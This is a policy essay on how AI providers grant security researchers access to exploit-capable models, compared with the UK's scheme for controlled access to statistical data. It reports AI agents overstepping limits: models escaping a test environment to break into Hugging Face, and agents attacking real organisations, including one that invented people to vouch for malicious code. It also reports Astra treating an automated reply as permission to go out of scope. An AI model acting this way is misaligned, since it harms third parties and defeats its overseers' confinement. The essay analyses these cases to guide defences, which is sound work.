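Many people who look for vulnerabilities have no employer to vouch for them. They include independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access, and Help Net Security says individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify. They can use this access for bug bounties and coordinated disclosure, but they can't get Red Team Access to develop exploits.

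OpenAI now has a similar rule. By the end of November it accepted applications for Daybreak Red only from organisations, though it says some individuals may have access as exceptions. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they have a paid plan, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't guarantee approval. A Blue user inside an organisation with Red approval can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra than an independent researcher with Blue, who gets the standard safeguards on that model.

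The main argument for excluding individuals from exploit work is that nobody supervises them. Nobody else controls an independent researcher's laptop, limits its network traffic or works beside her. If the provider sees something suspicious, it can ask only the person it suspects. She may also have too little money to pay for any harm she causes. A security key makes her account harder to steal but doesn't help the provider judge how she plans to use the model.

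However, independent researchers do find important flaws. The person who reported the WordPress flaw found it without an exploit-capable model from any trusted-access programme, and an expert with one could presumably do more. One case can't show how much independent researchers contribute overall. But Anthropic accepts a long-running bug bounty as proof that a company takes security seriously, so it evidently thinks inviting outsiders to attack a product is good practice. Those outsiders often need a working exploit to convince a company that a flaw matters.

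Anthropic's rules also separate individuals from firms less sharply than they appear to, because, as written, they set no minimum number of staff for testing firms. A researcher with a one-person company and a recent CVE credit in its name could apparently apply for Red Team Access if she can attest to the required controls, while an equally skilled researcher without a company can't. The company gives Anthropic a legal entity to deal with, but no manager to supervise her. If Anthropic excludes individuals because they lack supervision, it should ask one-person firms who supervises them.

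The British statistical scheme shows that an employer's backing isn't always necessary. An accredited economist whose university won't sign a connectivity agreement can still work in a safe room, because the facility supplies the control that her university doesn't. An AI provider has no such substitute when it lets a researcher use an exploit-capable model on her own computer. Until it does, excluding individuals from the strongest tools is a reasonable default, but there should be exceptions for people with a long public record of responsible reporting. They have a reputation to lose, and other researchers and software makers can vouch for them.

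### Sponsorship by a professional body

An expert firm can use the model on behalf of people who have no sponsor. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes Patch the Planet, in which the security company Trail of Bits checks AI-generated findings, helps develop fixes and coordinates disclosure with open-source maintainers. By November, 65 projects were taking part, and the work had led to 1,885 possible issues and 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches, about 69%. They benefit from the model without having to use it or qualify for unrestricted access. This doesn't help an independent researcher who wants to investigate her own ideas, because Trail of Bits and OpenAI hold the tools.

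A professional body could sponsor her instead. Anthropic already accepts FIRST membership and CREST accreditation as evidence from testing firms, but accepting a credential isn't sponsorship, because the body that issued it hasn't promised to supervise anyone's use of Claude and may face no consequences if a firm misuses it.

To act as a real sponsor, a body or a consortium of security organisations would have to take on more of an employer's job. It could interview researchers, check their past reports with the software makers who received them, and provide locked-down computers for exploit work. It could also run the missing training course and insure all its members. A provider could start the body with a small quota, perhaps the 25 seats that a Specialized Access team gets. The body would then have something to lose, because the provider could reduce the quota if the body chose people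 badly.

A professional body would have some of the same weaknesses as other sponsors. If it relied on membership fees, it would be tempted to admit too many people. It would also see its members much less often than an employer sees its staff, so it would need to look at their work as well as their references. And established researchers tend to vouch for people they already know, which could shut out a talented newcomer in a country where the body has few members. Provisional accreditation like the British scheme's, in which an experienced researcher answers for each newcomer, would give such people a way in. The body could arrange this even if the two had different employers or none.

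## Can security work be approved project by project, and fast enough?

The British statistical scheme approves studies one at a time, after checking whether each serves the public. An AI provider could copy this rule by asking a security tester to describe each job before the provider relaxes any safeguards. But she often can't say in advance what a job will involve, and if an intruder is already in her employer's network, she can't wait long for approval.

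### Weighing public benefit against risk

Ritchie and Tava would put purpose ahead of the other four dimensions. They describe the judgement behind a public-interest test like the British one. The data holder defines the project's scope, users and duration, then asks whether the likely benefits outweigh the costs and reasonable risks. If nobody can answer that question, Ritchie and Tava see no reason to take the project further.

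Ritchie and Tava admit that the comparison is hard, since nobody can measure many of the costs and benefits. But they think it should include the effects on society as well as on the data holder. An agency that refuses to share data doesn't risk its own reputation, so refusal can look neutral. But if the refusal blocks a study that could have improved a treatment, patients are worse off. Ritchie and Tava therefore think that a small risk to the data holder can be worth taking for a large benefit to society.

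The same reasoning applies to AI providers. A provider that refuses a request avoids the embarrassment of having its answer used to attack a hospital, but it may leave another hospital's defenders without help. A fair test would count the harm to both hospitals and give little weight to the provider's embarrassment.

The test is much less useful for choosing between applicants. The economist and the retailer looking for cheap labour would write very different proposals, but an honest tester and a criminal would both write that they look for flaws so that someone can fix them. Few criminals will state a malicious intent, so Anthropic's prohibition on requests that state one won't exclude most of them.

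### Why a research plan doesn't fit

The economist can name her datasets and variables months ahead, because the records will still be there when she gets approval. But in vulnerability research, each finding determines the next step. Suppose a tester's plan, written a week earlier, mentions only a hospital's appointments website. On the site she finds an outdated component that lets her read a settings file, the file contains a password, and the password opens the laboratory's database.

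An intrusion in July 2026 shows how far such a path can branch. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits, when the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. On the successful path, the models used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, then used stolen credentials to get into several groups of servers.

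A red team imitating this attack with the target's permission couldn't have listed those steps in an application. If it had needed approval for every change of method, reviewers would have received thousands of requests in less than a week.

AI also shortens some of the work itself. In OpenAI's August announcement, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose this customer's comment for a product launch, so the result probably isn't typical. But if even some jobs take a day, a review like the British one, which averages 56 working days, would take far longer than the job.

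A provider could copy the British "programme of research" and approve a tester for a year of "finding memory errors in web browsers". She could then change her method freely, but the provider still wouldn't know whose computers she was going to attack, which matters most to their owners.

### Permission from the target's owner

Target authorisation limits whose systems a tester may attack and can leave the method to her. A hospital might agree to let her test 12 named servers during the first two weeks of March, provided that she phones a named manager if anything breaks and doesn't disrupt the wards. She can then change technique as often as she likes without a new agreement.

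This makes it a closer counterpart to project approval than a research plan. The Australian worry about a second, unapproved use of data has an equivalent here. The tester might take an exploit she developed for the hospital and use it on a bank, which the hospital's permission doesn't cover.

In-house and government red teams must confirm to Anthropic that they get approval before each test, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see the approvals. It relies on each team to have a proper procedure and follow it, whereas the British authority reviews every project itself. Anthropic's list of evidence for testing firms doesn't include the same confirmation, although the tier allows only authorised tests. A small firm may submit a contract, but this shows only that one client agreed to one job.

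Anthropic also separates internal from external use. Internal use means security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and every approved user can do it. External use means work for customers or on a product customers use, and it needs further approval for each service. Independent bug bounty work counts as internal, even though the target belongs to another company. The division therefore depends partly on whom the work is for, and a provider can't tell from it alone whether someone has permission.

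| Target | Who can give permission | Anthropic's category | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own systems | The organisation | Internal | A supplier may own part of the system |
| A client's systems | The client, by contract | External | The client may not control everything it lists |
| A product with a bug bounty | Its maker, through published rules | Internal, if the work is independent | The rules may exclude some systems or methods |
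| Open-source code on the tester's machine | The tester | Internal, if the work is independent | Other people's machines have the same flaw |

Even an organisation's own systems can have several owners. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's models used a computer at the cloud company Modal Labs as a base. According to Forlini, Hugging Face later clarified that the models hadn't broken into Modal's own infrastructure, because a Modal customer had left its service open to the internet. That customer could have authorised a test of its service, but only Modal could have authorised an attack on the platform underneath. A hospital that tells a tester to try "all our systems" could easily include a machine owned by a software supplier.

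For client work, the contract gives a security firm permission to test. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude on a client's behalf, and Anthropic's October rules limited this work to systems that the client owns or operates. Anthropic approves the service as a whole, so the firm has to check that each client has the right to order a test. A careful firm would do so anyway, since attacking the wrong company could lead to a court case.

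Bug bounties are the easiest case for a provider to verify, because the software maker publishes which products are included and what it forbids. A researcher without an employer can therefore have valid permission. But individuals can get only Defense Access, so the software maker may invite her to demonstrate an attack that Anthropic won't let the model write.

Project approval is hardest to apply to open-source code. A researcher who attacks the Linux kernel on her own laptop has nobody else to ask for permission. Yet a flaw she finds may also exist on millions of other computers, and permission to test her own copy doesn't protect the people who use them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in one popular operating system's kernel that could give a user more control than the system should allow.

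The same problem arises with any commercial program that the researcher can install at home. Target authorisation works better for penetration testing, which attacks particular machines, than for finding new flaws in widely used software. When researchers look for new flaws, the provider also needs rules about what happens to the findings.

Providers could check more permissions than they do now. Customers who use Claude through a cloud company already have to run a command to prove to Anthropic that they administer the cloud account. Anthropic uses this to connect the account to its programme, but a similar check could show that a team controls a server it wants to attack. It would work for an organisation's own machines and for those of clients willing to run the command. It couldn't show that the administrator who ran it had the authority to approve an attack, so a provider would still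 need a name and a signature for risky tests.

A project's approved scope also has to apply to the model. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and to enforce those limits with permission settings, because a model can stray from its target even if its user keeps to the approved work.

### How long does approval take?

In October, Anthropic promised to aim for an answer to every applicant within seven business days. By December it had set separate targets for each tier:

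| Access | Target in October 2026 | Target in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Seven business days | Two days |
| Red Team | Seven business days | Two weeks, with current delays |
| Specialized | Seven business days | None |

Most defenders should now hear back sooner, while applicants for exploit work wait longer. Anthropic attributes the Red Team delays to high demand, and says Specialized Access takes even longer partly because the US government takes part in each review. A firm that already has access and wants to offer a managed service should expect to wait about another week.

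These are only targets, and Anthropic can meet them by asking for more information instead of deciding. After approval, an administrator usually has to switch on the access, and customers who get the Mythos model through a cloud company wait about five more business days. Even so, two weeks is less than a fifth of the average British wait for project approval.

Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly attackers work. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then look for organisations that haven't installed the fix. The time this takes varies greatly. Suppose attackers have a working exploit five days after a fix appears. A security team that already has access can spend all five days finding and protecting its exposed machines. A team that applies for Defense Access on the first day has three days left if Anthropic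 meets its target, and a team that applies for Red Team Access will probably hear after the attacks have started.

The team can do the most urgent work without Red Team Access. Anthropic's public models can help it patch known flaws, and Defense Access lets it check whether a reported flaw is real. Companies can usually schedule penetration tests weeks ahead. So it makes sense for Anthropic to answer Defense applicants first, though this won't help a team that quickly needs a working exploit to convince its managers to shut down a vulnerable system.

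An intrusion in progress leaves even less time. OpenAI's models began attacking Hugging Face on a Thursday and stopped the following Monday. If Hugging Face had noticed immediately and applied for something like Defense Access, a two-day review would have lasted half the attack. Anthropic doesn't say whether its two days include weekends, and if they don't, the answer would have arrived on Monday, the day the attack stopped.

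### The responders at Hugging Face

Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models while responding to an attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which required giving a model large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

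The company didn't name the models at first. Forlini later reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers.

Both American companies already had programmes for verified defenders when the intrusion happened. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced OpenAI's programme five months earlier, and Anthropic had launched its own in April.

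| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI announces its trusted-access programme |
| April | Anthropic launches the Cyber Verification Program |
| 9 July | OpenAI's models begin the intrusion |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and the refusals |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible and that Hugging Face has joined its trusted-access programme |
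| 10 August | OpenAI announces Daybreak Blue, which covers incident response |
| 6 October | Anthropic introduces Defense Access, which also covers it |

OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the intrusion was over (OpenAI, 2026). Membership of Anthropic's programme might have helped with Opus, but that programme didn't cover Fable in July.

The refusals seem to have done little lasting damage. Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and it doesn't claim that the delay helped the attackers get any further. But Hugging Face has many AI engineers, powerful computers and ready access to open models. A hospital in the same position might not have been able to switch to another model.

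Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the responder's account. He has a commercial reason to say this, since his business depends on open models, but the refusals did happen. In its own disclosure, however, the company says that the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

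There is also a good reason for those safeguards. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into helping by pretending to do defensive work. In the same article, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, says that providers should control who gets which capabilities instead of removing the safeguards. Hugging Face's experience supports him, because a provider that had already verified the company's security team could have treated its attack logs differently from the same logs sent by a stranger.

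### Approval before an emergency

The simplest remedy is for defenders to get approved before an incident, just as the economist can get accredited before she has a project. A security team with standing access could begin its analysis as soon as it noticed an intruder, and the provider would have had time to vet the team properly.

Many organisations won't think to apply for verification until it is too late. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude about new settings in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes. The safeguards blocked him, and the error message linked to Anthropic's verification form. That is a helpful way for a programmer to learn about the scheme during routine work, but a poor way for a hospital to learn about it while someone is stealing patient records.

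Standing access also creates more accounts for criminals to steal. If they got into one in 500 of OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces each year, they would gain four accounts with reduced safeguards annually. Strong login rules lower the risk, and a provider could lower it further by making holders of dormant accounts confirm their identity again before use. This check would have to take only minutes, or the organisation would lose the advantage of having applied early.

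Providers could instead approve the incident response firms that victims call. A hospital that has never heard of trusted access could then hire a firm that already has it. Under Anthropic's rules, the firm would need approval for a managed service, but the hospital wouldn't need its own. The hospital would have to pay the firm and show it sensitive logs, and a small number of firms could run out of staff if many organisations came under attack in the same week.

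Lawfare describes an earlier proposal for a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", in which AI developers would form small coalitions with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. The coalitions would mainly find and fix flaws in software that many others depend on. This could prevent emergencies, but a water company with an intruder in its network would still need someone to deal with that intrusion.

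### Partial access and pre-approved work

Anthropic grants a lower tier of access during a longer review, which is valuable to a team under attack because Defense Access includes incident response. This adds little security risk, since the team has already met the conditions for the lower tier. But the team still has to wait for that first approval, and Defense Access may not be enough if the team needs to reproduce the intruder's exploit to be sure it has closed the gap.

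It is also unclear how well Defense Access would have handled Hugging Face's logs. In Anthropic's own test, the safeguards at this tier blocked most attempts to carry out attacks. A responder's request contains many of the same commands, even though she only wants to know what they did. Anthropic would need to test the safeguards on logs from real intrusions, and publish the refusal rate, to show whether they distinguish responders' requests from attacks.

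OpenAI's Daybreak Blue goes further by lifting the outer filters for a whole class of approved work. Illumio's Alex Goller, quoted by Poireault, says Blue "fixes the gap" that stopped Hugging Face's responders, but Goller is probably too optimistic. The model itself can still refuse, and the models that refused Hugging Face came from Anthropic, whose filters OpenAI can't change.

Approving classes of work saves time because nobody has to review each incident. But an attacker can describe his work to fit an approved class. He could submit the log of his own failed attack, claim to be the victim, and ask the model why the intruder didn't get in. An answer useful to a defender would also help the attacker try again. A provider could reduce this risk by letting the model explain what happened but not repair a broken exploit. The explanation would still give the attacker some help, and the restriction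 would frustrate a responder who needs to know whether the next attempt might succeed.

### Emergency access with a later audit

A provider could also grant access during an emergency and check afterwards whether the request was genuine. At some hospitals, a doctor can similarly open an unconscious patient's file without the usual permission, and staff review the access later.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter in August that asked AI companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents, along with funding, training and practical support. A provider would still have to decide what counts as a major incident and who may declare one. Anthropic's instructions for applicants include no emergency route. OpenAI brought in Hugging Face within about a week of the intrusion, but Hugging Face is well known and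 OpenAI's own models had attacked it, so the case is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI would help an organization it didn't know.

The doctor's rule works partly because the hospital already knows who she is. An emergency scheme for AI would likewise be safest if organisations registered in advance, even without completing the full application. They could prove their legal identity and name two people who might ask for help in an emergency. Registration could be quick and free, since it wouldn't give access by itself.

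When one of those people reported an attack, the provider could grant 72 hours of access to analyse logs and malware. It would keep the prompts and answers, and the organisation would have to supply evidence of the incident within a month. A national cybersecurity agency could confirm serious cases. If the organisation had invented the emergency, the provider could ban it and report it to the police.

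The most awkward problem is that a real emergency makes identity checks less reliable. Hugging Face's intruder had stolen credentials, and a human criminal in the same position might be able to email the provider as the victim's head of security. The provider should therefore phone the registered contact on a number it had recorded earlier, and ask the second person for confirmation. This might take an hour, a reasonable delay to avoid giving an intruder access to the model.

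A later audit also can't undo harm. If a doctor reads a celebrity's file out of curiosity, her employer can dismiss her, but the celebrity has still lost some privacy. An attacker who gets a working exploit could use it on thousands of computers before the audit begins. Emergency access is therefore much easier to justify for analysis than for writing exploits. Teams that expect to need exploits in a crisis should get Red Team Access beforehand.

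### A model that needs no approval

Hugging Face itself advises having a capable model tested and ready on one's own computers before an incident. Rob T. Lee, in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, agrees: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." His post recommends a report he co-wrote on the incident, and he says readers should discount his enthusiasm.

Running the model locally also keeps the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the organisation, and it protects the team from losing access to a hosted model for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Forlini reports that in June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards.

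However, running a local model takes money and skill. Organisations have to buy or rent suitable computers, keep the model up to date, and practise with it before they need it. Large companies can do this, but a small water utility probably can't, and it may also have the fewest staff to fill in application forms. For such organisations, an incident response firm with its own approval and its own local model is likely to be more useful than approval or a local model alone.

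## Can exploit work be confined to a controlled environment?

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers decides where the work happens and who can watch it. With a hosted model, the provider controls the computers that produce the answers, but the user controls where those answers are used. A statistical agency controls both, so its safe settings are hard for an AI provider to match.

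### How a secure research environment confines work

The labour economist views her records by remotely controlling a computer inside the facility, so the records never reach her laptop. She can't download files or copy text out, and the computer has no open internet connection, so she can't email herself a table. If she needs outside code or another dataset, staff check it and load it for her. The system logs her sessions so the agency can later see who opened what. Her results leave the facility only after someone has reviewed them.

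Each of these controls would be weak alone. A ban on downloads, for example, achieves little if a researcher can paste records into a web form. The controls work in combination because the researcher already has everything she needs inside the environment, and her work doesn't have to affect anything outside it until she publishes.

### Where the model runs and where the work happens

Part of this design carries over to AI. Users can't copy a hosted model, just as researchers can't take microdata out of the facility. The provider can also log requests and close accounts.

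When a model writes an exploit, the exploit leaves the provider's servers at once as part of the answer. The equivalent for a data agency would be to guard its statistical software closely but let researchers take the records home.

The gap is wider when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. The model sends commands from the provider's servers, a program on the tester's machine runs them, and the model reads the results and chooses the next command. If a hospital has asked the tester to test 12 of its servers, all the effects occur on the hospital's network. The provider doesn't own that network and sees only what the model reads.

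A penetration tester can't usually bring the hospital inside the provider's walls. So providers ask customers to secure their own end.

### Logins, devices and networks

Anthropic's requirements differ by tier, and the rules for Defense Access change on 15 December 2026:

| Control | Defense Access before 15 December | Defense Access from 15 December | Red Team and Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
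| Login | Any multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login | Phishing-resistant login |
| API keys | Allowed if they expire within seven days | Not allowed | Turned off |
| Devices | No rule | No rule | Organisation controls them |
| Outgoing connections | No rule | No rule | Organisation limits them |

With an ordinary multi-factor login, the user types a password and then a short code. A criminal can build a fake login page, collect both, and use them on the real site within seconds. A phishing-resistant login uses something such as a hardware security key, a device that checks the site's address and won't give a fake page anything the criminal can use. OpenAI has required these keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. The keys also make it harder to lend a login, as researchers did at UK Biobank, because the lender can't use the key until it's returned.

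An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. Programmers sometimes leave one in code that they publish, much as Biobank's researchers left health data there. If a key expires after seven days, a thief who takes it at a random moment has three and a half days to use it on average. That is a long time, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a pass that soon expires. (Anthropic's help page asks Red Team applicants to confirm that they replace keys every seven days, but its set-up instructions tell them to turn keys off. The table shows the stricter rule.)

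Limits on outgoing connections are the closest equivalent to the data centre's lack of internet access. The hospital's tester could use a machine that connects only to the model provider and the 12 servers she has permission to attack. If she mistyped an address, the connection would fail harmlessly. But if she takes control of one of the 12 servers and it can reach the internet, the attack can continue from there, so the hospital has to restrict the targets' connections too.

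Anthropic asks organisations to attest to these controls, while the UK Statistics Authority asks a data facility for evidence that its controls work. Defense Access has no rule about devices or outgoing connections. This is probably right for a volunteer who maintains open-source software at home, but it means the biggest tier depends almost entirely on the login, which can only keep out unauthorised people.

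### The reported unauthorised access to Mythos

Bloomberg first reported on 21 April 2026 that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview that month, when it was open only to Project Glasswing's participants. According to Fortune (2026), a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. The Next Web adds that the group, which collects information about unreleased models, had used Mythos regularly since then and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

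Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor.

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, and shows that nobody had shut them out by then. The evidence about how they got in is weaker because it comes from unnamed people and one news organisation. No copy of the model is reported to have left the servers, so Anthropic could still close the route once it found how they got in.

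If the reports are right, the weak point was a supplier, and Anthropic's rules for customers wouldn't have covered it. An opinion piece in TechRadar argues more generally that a company can restrict a model by policy while support staff, contractors and partners can still reach it. The British data scheme at least requires accreditation for everyone who sees the records, including academics who only want to review a paper.

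### Who may read the prompts?

Logs in a data centre record what researchers do with the agency's data, whereas an AI provider's logs contain the customer's own secrets. A hospital's prompts might include its source code, a map of its network and a description of a flaw it hasn't fixed. If a provider keeps such prompts from hundreds of security teams, anyone who steals them gets an up-to-date list of ways to break into those organisations.

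The provider still has good reasons to want records of past requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that checks each request alone and keeps no record of it can't detect this pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals have used stolen customer credentials, which is hard to spot without comparing activity over time.

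Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of most business customers that previously had zero data retention. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes everything after 30 days except flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep.

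Keeping conversations for 30 days gives investigators little time. If a hospital discovers a break-in six weeks after it happened and asks whether Claude was used, any relevant conversation will already have been deleted unless a filter flagged it. UK Biobank could at least search records going back almost two years.

Participants in Anthropic's verification programme must accept data retention unless their organisation holds an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. An exempt organisation can use the programme with zero retention, but only for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations. For now, Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers that are exempt from retention, and the others can't join even if they would let Anthropic read their flagged prompts.

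Anthropic's planned answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The customer would keep the logs in its own cloud account and could encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems would still search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, but the alerts would go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee would need to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026.

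OpenAI promotes zero data retention as a selling point. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across many requests while the customer keeps the logs, or the only keys to them. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act.

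Telling a bank that a thief has stolen its credentials is the right response, but if the customer is the attacker, an alert that goes only to the customer warns the suspect. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the company would deal with a customer that ignored the alerts it received. OpenAI's arrangement is better here because OpenAI also learns of the problem.

But even OpenAI's signal would be of little use for an approved red team, because its members' routine work would trigger alerts such as "exploit development, severe". Telling an authorised test from an attack requires knowing the target, which is in the prompts OpenAI has promised not to read. Customers could register the systems they are authorised to attack, and the automated monitor could report only activity aimed at other systems. The provider would then learn of a possible attack without reading the client's secrets.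 This wouldn't help with research on widely used software, where testers target their own copies.

OpenAI has also kept some ability to inspect how customers use its models. When it expanded trusted access in April, it warned that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero-retention use, especially through other companies' platforms, as Help Net Security reported. Under its current developer documentation, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. Staff may then read flagged content. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to honest customers but also gives anyone misusing a model time to stop.

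### Tools that leave their permitted scope

The Five Safes covers researchers who make mistakes and researchers who cheat. It has no question about whether the software itself might break out of the controlled environment, because a statistics package doesn't do that when a calculation proves difficult.

AI agents sometimes do something close to this. In its plans for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treats the model taking unauthorised action as a separate route to serious harm, alongside malicious users. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show why:

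| Test | How the organisers meant to confine it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, July | Isolated environment | Models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests with an outside firm, disclosed in July | Simulated targets only | A set-up error left the internet open, and models reached three real organisations |
| OpenAI's test with the security firm Irregular | The model was told it had no internet | It did, and a made-up target shared its name with a real website, which the model exploited |
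| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July | Simulated targets, with the internet deliberately open | Agents acted against real people and organisations |

Only the first of these was an escape from a working enclosure. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues for distinguishing such a breakout from a badly configured test. It also reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario, so the middle two rows may not be independent evidence. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports OpenAI's view that its model believed the real website was part of the exercise.

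Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. That rate is a poor measure of the danger, because in most runs the model presumably had no open route to a real system. More worryingly, SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the fullest account. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the companies' safeguard classifiers and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It stopped every run within an hour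 of the security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days before the alert.

Of the 10 runs, nine came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. These figures can't give a reliable rate for either model because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and used what earlier ones had left online, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

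The developer and blogger Simon Willison calls it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when the network was open and the filters were off. He is right about the set-up, and AISI largely agrees. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which made the task look impossible to complete within the rules, and OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they could use the internet for. But a verified tester may create similar conditions, because her tier relaxes the safeguards, her work may need a network connection, and her instructions will sometimes be incomplete.

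In September AISI tested whether clearer conditions would help, this time entirely in simulation and again with OpenAI's classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope:

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
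| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally went outside that scope. It often sent a request for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even after reasoning that no person had written it.

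AISI warns that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The figure also counts completed attacks, so part of the rise could reflect greater skill rather than more frequent attempts. The rate should be lower with the classifiers on, since they are designed to block this kind of activity.

By contrast, OpenAI says its own tests show that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on over 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI's findings and OpenAI's could both be true, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI built its test around earlier incidents. A security tester's work is much closer to AISI's test, so she should give AISI's result more weight.

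Even a model that almost always follows instructions would need a controlled environment. GPT-6 Cyber kept to its targets 99.93% of the time, which still implies about seven lapses in 10,000 attempts, and an agent can make thousands of attempts in a few days.

So the limits have to be outside the model, where it can't reinterpret them. A firewall that blocks every address except the 12 servers works however the model interprets "scope". In TechRadar's scheme, a model may read and analyse material freely, a person checks anything it recommends, and a separate system must approve any action it takes. The article also says the customer should be able to cut the model off quickly and should keep logs where the model can't alter them. OpenAI encourages customers of Codex, its coding agent, to turn on an automatic review that checks risky commands before they run.

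The companies and AISI have also tightened their own tests. OpenAI paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and now monitors the model's reasoning and can interrupt a dangerous run. AISI paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of them around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring of each run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These measures are sensible precedents for customers, though a small testing firm would struggle to copy them alone.

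Data agencies also have a direct interest in whether exploit work can be confined. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public.

### A provider's range or the user's own network

A provider could solve part of the problem by hosting the work on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. Testers could log in remotely and use the model there on copies of software, but they would need a review before taking anything out. This would be the closest match to a secure research environment.

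Results from AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, suggest that serious exploit work is possible in a controlled environment. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran every test with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra still took over the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The models started from a machine with common security tools installed, and built or repaired others as needed. In July AISI had opened the internet so that agents could fetch tools, but a range's operator can install them beforehand, as a data centre does with statistical software.

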